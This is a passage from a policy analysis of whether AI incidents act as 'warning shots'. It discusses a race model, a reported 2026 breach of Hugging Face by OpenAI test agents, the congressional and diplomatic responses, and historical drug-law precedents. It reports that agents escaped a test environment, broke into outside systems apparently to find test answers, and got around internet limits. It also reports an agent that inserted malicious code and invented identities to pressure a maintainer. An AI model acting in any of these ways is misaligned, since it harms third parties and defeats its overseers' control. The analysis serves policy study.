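COVID-19, the obvious precedent, caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and both this analysis and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argue that the world learned too little from it. The supplement's example is research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Experts took seriously the possibility that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, but such research was still continuing with few restrictions in August 2025. The US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Governments did respond to the pandemic by amending the health regulations and negotiating the still unfinished Pandemic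 Agreement, but they did not ban the research.

It would be easier to show that AI was involved in a cyberattack. In 2025 Anthropic discovered attackers using its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an operation autonomously. In another case, involving nine Mexican government agencies, code changed too quickly for people to have written it unaided. But attacks like these could become familiar before any of them shocks the public.

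Whether people heed an attack as a warning depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how clever it is. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which impressed security specialists but few other people. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped deliveries, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

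A cyberattack might still produce little opposition to AI. Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. And if a hostile state attacked during an international crisis, most people would be angry at the state rather than at AI. Military uses of AI may also produce little opposition. If one army's AI-designed drones easily defeat another's, both armies will probably want better AI.

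The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Success looks unlikely because an event would have to meet so many criteria at once. If it had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each of seven criteria independently, it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of meeting them all. But there could be many events, and if ten such events were independent, there would be about a 58 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. They probably aren't independent, since a public that sees AI as the best defence after one attack may well see it that way after the next.

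The criteria may also not all be necessary. The hole in the ozone layer was invisible, opened over several years and left most people's daily lives unchanged, but governments still signed the Montreal Protocol. Mass shootings are sudden and visceral, and the role of guns is clear, but Luca and colleagues found that Republican legislatures loosened gun laws afterwards. These cases suggest that backlash and a ready response matter more than how dramatic the event is.

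The analysis also sets a high standard for success. An accident that led only to mandatory reporting of AI incidents would not meet it, though the reports might make the next accident easier to understand. The analysis accepts that many steps like this could lead to effective rules, but doubts there will be time for them.

### Would a warning matter in a race?

Suppose a warning does convince everyone that the danger is greater than they had thought. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors might race just as hard. His model has two players, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence. The payoffs are

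Lead = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follow = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe system, and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. The probability that the system is safe is π. If it isn't, each player loses D, regardless of who deployed it. I is what the leader spends. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

Lead − Follow = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The terms containing D are identical and cancel, so a player who compares leading with following will make the same choice however bad the catastrophe would be.

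For example, let V be 100, π 0.8, I 10, S zero and D 1,000. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower expects −200, so leading is better by 70. If D rises to 10,000, the leader expects −1,930 and the follower −2,000. Leading is still better by 70, although both would be much better off if nobody deployed the system. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. This region gets wider as D increases.

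The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the other deploys with probability q, and that both get zero if neither does. With S at zero, the comparison becomes

Lead − Wait = πV − I − (1 − q)(1 − π)D

Now D cancels out only when q is 1. If q is 0.5 and D is 500, leading is better than waiting by 20. If a warning shot convinces the players that D is 1,000, waiting is better than leading by 30.

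Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. He also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way.

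More competitors bring the situation closer to Tan's. If five rivals each independently have a 50 per cent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one will is about 97 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, D would have to exceed about 11,200 to deter anyone. So a warning might restrain two governments that can watch each other but fail to restrain half a dozen companies.

Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news about D, but people could also learn from an accident that their systems are less likely to be safe than they thought. A lower π reduces the advantage of leading even in his model, though in the example π would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 before the advantage disappeared. Safety also improves with research time in the model, but Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, which leaves out the possibility that both players wait a year and deploy something safer.

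A warning could even speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. With S at zero, the comparison then becomes

Lead − Follow = π(self)V − I + D[π(self) − π(rival)]

If a company thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, a D of 1,000 adds 100 to its incentive to go first, and a D of 10,000 adds 1,000. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It becomes negative if the company thinks its rival is safer, so it may matter a great deal whose system caused the accident.

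Tan concludes that a warning shot will work only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs. One option is a liability that only the deploying player pays, which wouldn't cancel. In his model, it would have to be twice D, the cost of a global catastrophe, to make the leader act in everyone's interest. He admits that nobody could put up that much collateral, but a smaller liability would still help. Another option is to share the prize so that both sides gain equally from a safe system (S = 0.5) and neither gains by rushing. Either option would need an authority that the players can't ignore, which is easier to imagine for companies under one government than for rival states.

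*Warning shots: a theory*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, is more hopeful and doubts that politicians need a disaster before they act. It argues that they could usually wait for other kinds of disaster to happen first because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI failure could kill them too, so once they understand this, they should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. A reader objected that most people change such beliefs for emotional reasons, and suggested vivid fictional scenarios as a substitute for a real accident.

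The post's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. It says the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed, at least officially, that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. But the two governments couldn't settle those details in 1946, although both understood the bomb very well by then.

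## Did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face act as a warning shot?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. Its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement, got out of the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

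The known damage was small. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. Attribution, one of the eight criteria for a useful warning, was unusually clear because the agents' developer admitted what they had done.

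The attack was a warning shot in the usual sense. It is harder to say whether it led to any preventive measures, because much AI policy work was already under way before July.

### The companies

The companies acted first. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all tool-use training of its most capable models.

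These pauses slowed the companies down in a competitive market, and no law required them. But each company can end its own pause at any time. The companies were also responding to several incidents, not only the attack on Hugging Face, since other AI companies had found that their models had broken into outside systems too.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Rivals rarely agree on something like this, but a public statement commits them to little. Each company would do best if the others slowed down and it didn't, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do without some way of checking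 on one another.

President Trump dismissed the calls two days later. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

### Two bills written before the news broke

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI. The sponsors had started work on both before anyone outside the two companies knew about the attack, so neither began as a response to it.

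The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and report safety incidents. It turned one part of a broader draft law into a separate bill. Its main sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had released that draft on 4 June, about five weeks before the attack. The draft would already have required developers to report critical safety incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and it provided for independent organisations to check developers' work, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

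The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, posted a text dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), said the bill addressed the problems the attack had caused.

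As Kingdon's account of policy streams would predict, the sponsors attached finished proposals to a new problem. Because the proposals predated the attack, we can't credit it with the idea for either bill. At most, the attack affected when the sponsors introduced them and how much support the bills received.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered this attack?

Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. The department could then order a company to restrict or shut down the system, and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds of covered incident:

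- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

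The attack on Hugging Face fits the last description fairly well. But under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to find a system's flaws). The attack began inside a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that it wasn't covered.

A lawyer for the government could answer that the test covered only what the agents did inside the test environment, not what they did on another company's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing".

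The bill also might not cover an incident like this one, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) treats as open. It applies to companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, whereas the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers test whether their systems will misbehave by tempting them to, and they might test less if each instance of misbehavior could lead to a government order. A narrower exclusion could serve the same purpose, for example by exempting tests only if the system doesn't affect any computer whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. That would still exempt a test in which a model tried to sabotage its own shutdown in a sealed laboratory, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

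Lieu and Moran were able to act within days because they had a text ready, but they had written it for a different kind of accident, and they kept the exclusion when they introduced it.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering what happened. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend even the internal use of a model, but only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The theft of a few credentials probably wouldn't qualify.

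### What Congress did next

The Stop Rogue AI Act is easier to connect with the attack, because its sponsors, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, used Hugging Face as their example when they announced it on 9 September. They want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards that help organisations find, identify, monitor and cut off AI agents on their networks. Gottheimer compared this to giving every agent a driver's licence, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

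Such standards could help a hospital find an agent that a supplier had installed without telling anyone. Better monitoring might also help a company notice an intruder, but an agent that breaks in from outside is unlikely to have a licence. The standards would do little to stop a developer from losing control of its agents. Lawler rejected slower development, saying that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that other countries would get ahead. Amodei and Lawler drew nearly opposite lessons from the same summer of AI incidents.

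None of these bills was close to passing in mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police", and senators from both parties had competing plans, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The House had only a week left before its break for the midterm election campaign.

On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. He worried that doctors might have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could mean more delay (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

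Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, held a subcommittee hearing on "rogue" agents on 30 September. He wanted to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that criminal hacking laws may not work well here because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard written for human defendants. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wanted to require outside evaluations during development and internal use, the stage when this attack happened.

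Hawley's position at the hearing was also far from his party's. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China. Altman declined an invitation to the hearing. By mid-November Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had a liability bill, but Congress had not passed it.

The midterm elections on 3 November changed who would control Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership in January. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding certain obligations.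 Her revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to it.

A new majority might still fail to enact a law, because Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if Democrats were united, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

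In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to use contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out the causes quickly, then advise Congress how to respond. The caucus can't make rules, but it could shorten the time between the next incident and a relevant bill.

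### A voluntary accord and a hotline

On 29 September Trump and AI executives announced an accord that describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to put in place. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord doesn't require companies to report to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

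Diplomacy moved faster than legislation. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States had kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

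A channel could be very useful in a case like the July attack. Suppose an American company's agents escaped a test and got into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them, and a quick message explaining the accident could prevent retaliation. But they would have to believe it, and a government that had launched an attack might send the same message. The channel would work better if the sender could include evidence, such as records of what the agents had done.

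That evidence would have to come from the companies, but Lee and Hedlin say American and Chinese AI companies don't currently give their governments the information such a channel would need. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it was also unclear in mid-November what counted as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

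| Response | Stage reached by early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company training pauses | Carried out in August and September | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in committee | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed; in committee, revision under way | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | No |
| White House accord | Adopted by the companies that signed it | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in principle; details unsettled in mid-November | No |
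| Human control of military AI decisions | Announced orally | No |
| House AI caucus | Launched in November | No power to make rules |

### Did the attack change voters' minds?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This may not reflect a public response to the summer's incidents, because the question combined AI with data centres, and people may feel very differently about the two.

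Suppose 50 per cent of voters cared about data centres, 10 per cent cared about dangerous AI systems, and 4 per cent cared about both. Then 50 + 10 − 4 = 56 per cent would say that AI and data centres mattered to them. The total would be the same if the first two figures were swapped, because someone worried about an electricity bill would give the same answer as someone worried about human extinction.

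Other evidence suggests that data centres account for a lot of it. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on restricting their construction, and voters sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Critics say data centres raise power bills and create few jobs. Those complaints have nothing to do with Hugging Face, and members of Congress were already proposing legislation on data centres' energy costs in April.

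Some of the winners did campaign on the dangers of AI. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and make breach reporting compulsory. But a poll taken only in November wouldn't isolate the attack's effect, even if it asked only about dangerous AI, because by then voters had also heard about Coxon's accusations and Amodei's essay.

A better test would be a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after July. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that commissions polls, found that 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI systems. Lieu's office cited this result two days after OpenAI's admission, so pollsters had probably done most or all of the interviews before the admission. If so, the public already supported the main idea of the Kill Switch Act, and the attack could hardly have made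 it much more popular. The attack could still have made people care more about AI safety, but to detect that, pollsters would have to ask how important the issue is compared with, say, the cost of living.

### Three ways to read the response

The attack may have opened a window for new policy. Lieu said on 6 August that further hacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent. The Stop Rogue AI Act and Hawley's hearing were both largely about incidents of this kind and might not have happened without them. The agreement on a US–China channel came only about ten weeks after the attack, though the two governments may have discussed something similar earlier.

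The policy activity that followed the attack may also have just continued an earlier trend. By early June, Illinois lawmakers had passed a bill on frontier AI safety, Trump had signed an order on AI security, and Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Six months later, its successor was still in committee. If the attack had made Congress much more willing to legislate, the strongest existing proposal would probably have got further.

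Congress seemed most alarmed in September, about two months after the attack, and Roll Call linked lawmakers' concern to warnings from the industry, which also makes the attack's effect harder to judge. The attack may have contributed indirectly by making people inside AI companies more willing to speak out. But Coxon and Amodei might have spoken out anyway, since both were worried about much more than the attack.

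A third reading is that companies and the White House used up the available attention on voluntary measures. The accord let opponents of regulation say that the industry was dealing with the problem. But it probably didn't stop a law from passing, because two weeks earlier no bill had enough support and Johnson had said that companies could regulate themselves. Interest in legislation also continued after the accord. At Hawley's hearing, the day after the signing, Senator Andy Kim said there was growing understanding that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough.

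The trend explains most of what had happened by December. The attack added urgency and may have brought the two July bills forward. The companies' pauses are the strongest evidence that it did more. Even some of the Kill Switch Act's supporters don't seem to have seen the attack as a turning point. In the press release that cited the attack, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". He may have written this before he knew about the attack, but the sponsors still chose to include it.

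It is also early. The Chernobyl conventions took only five months, but the Montreal Protocol took two years.

A scandal from the same autumn shows that the US government could act faster on AI in some circumstances. On 29 October the press reported that US officials suspected a business contact of Nvidia's chief executive of spying for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips abroad, and leaders of both parties supported putting tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. The department may already have been preparing the rule. Unlike the bills on rogue agents, the rule could be issued under the department's existing legal powers, without waiting for Congress, and it fitted the wish to stay ahead of China.

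### What would settle it?

The wording of the first federal law on AI incidents, if one passes, will help show how the attack influenced it. If the law closely follows the June draft, the attack probably affected its timing more than its content. If it covers escapes from internal tests, which few people outside the industry had reason to think about before July, the attack is a likely source of that provision. Congress could still pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January, as Lieu wants.

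Researchers could also compare how much the number of state bills grew on different AI subjects. They can't compare states that experienced the attack with states that didn't, as Luca and colleagues did with shootings, because everybody heard about it at the same time. Suppose state legislators were introducing ten bills a month on AI agents and security before July and twenty on chatbots and children. If those numbers rose to thirty and forty, bills on agents would have tripled while bills on children only doubled, which would suggest an effect beyond the general growth of interest in AI. If both had doubled, the general trend would be enough to explain the rise. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the July attack from that of later incidents, perhaps by looking at bills that legislators drafted in August.

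The best evidence about the accord would be how companies act when complying hurts their business. If auditors publish a critical report and a company delays a profitable model because of it, the voluntary measures will have achieved something. If legislators who had supported a mandatory bill start citing the accord as a reason to drop the bill, that would support the view that the accord used up the attention the attack had drawn.

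The incident channel will be easier to check. The two governments could name the officials who will staff it, define what counts as an incident and run an exercise. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gave them an early chance to do the first two.

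## What preparation makes a window more useful?

People can prepare more than finished bills like Lieu and Moran's. In 2026 Mark Kagach and Elias Schlie, who hope warning shots will lead to international cooperation on AI, listed projects that also include catching incidents early, explaining the danger to the public beforehand and planning the first days after an event. They caution that the best strategies would work even if no warning shot came.

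### Drafting: two American drug laws

In 1933 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was enforcing a weak law from 1906. The government prosecuted the maker of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes, but the maker was acquitted. Officials and a few outside lawyers wrote a replacement for the 1906 law in less than three months, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced it that June. Drug makers, apple growers and other interests then fought over the bill for five years, as Cavers, one of the lawyers, describes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*.

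In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for infections. Its staff had checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance, but not whether the solvent was poisonous. The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The law required no safety test, and the FDA could legally seize the medicine only because "elixir" meant a solution containing alcohol and this one had none.

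FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with reshaping the bill's drug provisions and pushing it through Congress. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) discusses this kind of account as the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs up the public and politicians respond with regulation. Cavers makes the deaths look less decisive, since he thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) adds that the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, although Congress had stalled.

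Cavers also thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have let the FDA seize the elixir as dangerous, but only once it was on sale. After the deaths, Copeland proposed a separate bill requiring new drugs to be shown to be safe before they were sold. A House committee then put a fuller version of that requirement into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

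So the draft was useful mainly because Congress could add one section to a bill whose other sections it had already debated for years. The deaths did much less to advance the drafters' other aims. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which the bill's supporters had resisted because they thought the commission's penalties were too weak. In June the House sided with apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, and voted to let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation for the whole country. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened this provision.

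Congress amended the law in 1962, after another drug disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the drug industry in 1959, largely because of its prices. His bill would have required companies to license patented drugs to competitors after three years and to provide evidence that their drugs worked. By early July 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of what he wanted. Then the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Congress passed the amendments that October.

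The 1962 law is best known for requiring evidence that a drug works, but this had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market with powers the FDA already had under the 1938 law. Other provisions were more relevant to the disaster, such as the one requiring companies to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Previously, they could start selling a drug if the agency didn't object in time. Congress left out the compulsory licences.

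Both laws support Kingdon's view that politicians use a crisis to pass proposals they already have. But legislators changed both drafts before passing them. Kefauver lost the part aimed at prices, and Copeland's bill lacked the part that the deaths made urgent. A group that expects a window might therefore do better to write several sections that legislators can drop or replace than one bill that works only as a whole. Both cases ended in a law, though, so we can't learn from them how many good drafts nobody used.

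The drafters were in a hurry to introduce their bill before the session ended, so they asked the industries for their opinions without showing them a text. This aroused suspicion that the drafters could never completely remove. Cavers later thought they should have waited and circulated the draft first. A window may leave no time for this, which is a good reason to show a draft to its likely opponents before the window opens.

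### Detecting incidents and finding their cause

A draft helps only if someone notices the event. Kagach and Schlie want capability tests for AI systems, incident reports, monitoring of computing power, and channels for whistleblowers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) shows how much can go unnoticed without them. After Hugging Face announced the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The earliest was in April, about three months before.

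The institute, an American think tank, found that in all of the summer's incidents some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. Developers can check for all of these before a test begins. Hugging Face may also have been unusually well prepared because it already used AI to defend its systems, whereas a hospital or a small charity might never have noticed the incident.

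The institute had already proposed a way to track such behaviour. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method called "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list the behaviours that would signal a threat, which are the indicators. Then they look for documented evidence of them, which are the indications. This makes it harder to decide after an incident that the behaviour was never important. The seven indicators are:

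- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to behave well.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or situations.
- **Deception:** giving people false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond set limits.
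- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but is wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, an AI learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the AI ignored it and ran to the right.
- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates.

The scheme also has warning levels, which these descriptions shorten.

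| Level | What analysts observe |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns in real use, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has fundamentally failed, with harm on a large scale |

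In August the American institute rated the summer's incidents at Level 2. One occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The American institute counted three indicators in this case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Its own table lists a single case with three indicators under Level 4.

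The rating may still be sensible. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Here they could, because the maintainer refused the code. But the full table joins many of its conditions with "and/or", so it is unclear how many must be met, and careful readers could put the same incident at Level 2 or Level 4. That ambiguity is tolerable in a commentary, but if a law required companies to stop testing at Level 3, they would dispute the rating in court.

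*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which avoids counting indicators. However, a warning system most needs to catch early incidents that hurt nobody but involve alarming behaviour, and these would score low on severity.

The main obstacle to detection is that AI companies have the best evidence and the most to lose by publishing it. A reader of Kagach and Schlie's list made this point and added that customers who depend on a system will want a quick patch rather than a shutdown. Even clear attribution doesn't guarantee new laws, as the months after the attack on Hugging Face showed.

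### Teaching people what an event would mean

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. She imagines an AI that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news reaches the public one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

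Her example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had thought for years about whether machines could master human language and what would follow if they did. When she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job in another field to campaign. She compares her earlier thinking to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT knocked over. She thinks the benefit of a warning shot is proportional to the work people have done beforehand.

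Some readers replied that windows should still affect how campaigners spend their effort. One accepted that most of the slow work of persuasion is necessary anyway, but thought that someone who expects sudden opportunities would do a few things differently. They might keep money in reserve, for instance, or pay someone to keep a bill up to date. Elmore agreed with these suggestions. Her point was that a movement can't exploit a big event unless some of its members have been doing the steady work all along. They seem to disagree mostly about how much effort should go to steady work and how much to preparing for sudden opportunities.

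Another reader thought campaigners were wrong to see accidents mainly as a source of political will. Governments already want aircraft to be safe, and investigators examining a crash learn in detail how it happened. If AI accidents are similar, the most useful preparation might be to preserve records of what agents do and decide in advance who may examine those records.

The 1938 drug law is a difficult case for Elmore because it passed with very little public understanding. Cavers wrote that even people who were usually well informed knew little or nothing about the bill. As far as he could tell, the New York Times put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*,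 gives the public a larger role and questions when, or even whether, the law would have passed without public support.

Both could be right if most of the pressure for the bill came from a small part of the public. National women's organisations followed the bill closely, and fourteen of them jointly prepared a criticism of one weakened version. The scientists and engineers in Birkland's earthquake study were a similarly small group. Elmore could fairly answer that nobody needs a theory to see what is wrong with poisoned medicine. Her argument is more convincing for an AI accident whose connection to a larger danger is hard to see.

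But she also says that people basically agree a pause would be good and just don't treat it as their top issue. If so, most of them don't need persuading, and a dramatic event can draw their attention to the subject without years of teaching.

Kagach and Schlie worry that people will get used to AI risk if they hear slightly worse news every week. They suggest that government AI institutes publish one prominent joint report every six months. They cite experiments by Rachit Dubey, in which people were more concerned about climate change when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed temperatures. The experiments are decent evidence for presenting results as clear thresholds, such as whether a model can escape a standard test environment, but much weaker evidence for publishing less often. A six-month wait could also be harmful if a result was urgent.

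### Coalitions and trusted contacts

People who want the same law may want it for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do that doesn't require agreement on why. One group might worry about biased hiring software and another about AI agents that escape their developers' control. Both could support a law that makes companies report failures, and they could write it together without deciding which problem is worse.

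Stix and Maas think experts lose influence when they are divided. Their example is a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which left people with a caricature of the field. Their main success story is a group of natural and social scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The group agreed on specific policies and kept in touch with American officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

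A handful of selected cases can't show how much unity matters. The two superpowers also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. And unity makes a group more influential whether or not its policy is good. When Kagach and Schlie called for consensus among people who work on AI safety, a reader replied that this could produce a false consensus within a small group. The reader preferred to map the disagreements and support flexible policies that could be adapted to later events.

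A coalition also needs people in government who will respond when it contacts them. White's monetary plan benefited greatly from already being inside the US Treasury. But talking to officials can have side effects. *We might get lucky with AGI warning shots* describes its author's earlier worry that governments would respond by investing in AI and speeding it up. The author dropped this worry once ChatGPT had started a race anyway.

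Contacts also go out of date. A group that had spent two years getting to know only Republican committee chairs in Congress would have lost much of its access after the November 2026 midterm elections. Getting to know people in both parties takes more work, but the extra work is easier to justify if nobody knows when the window will open.

### Bodies that can call a meeting

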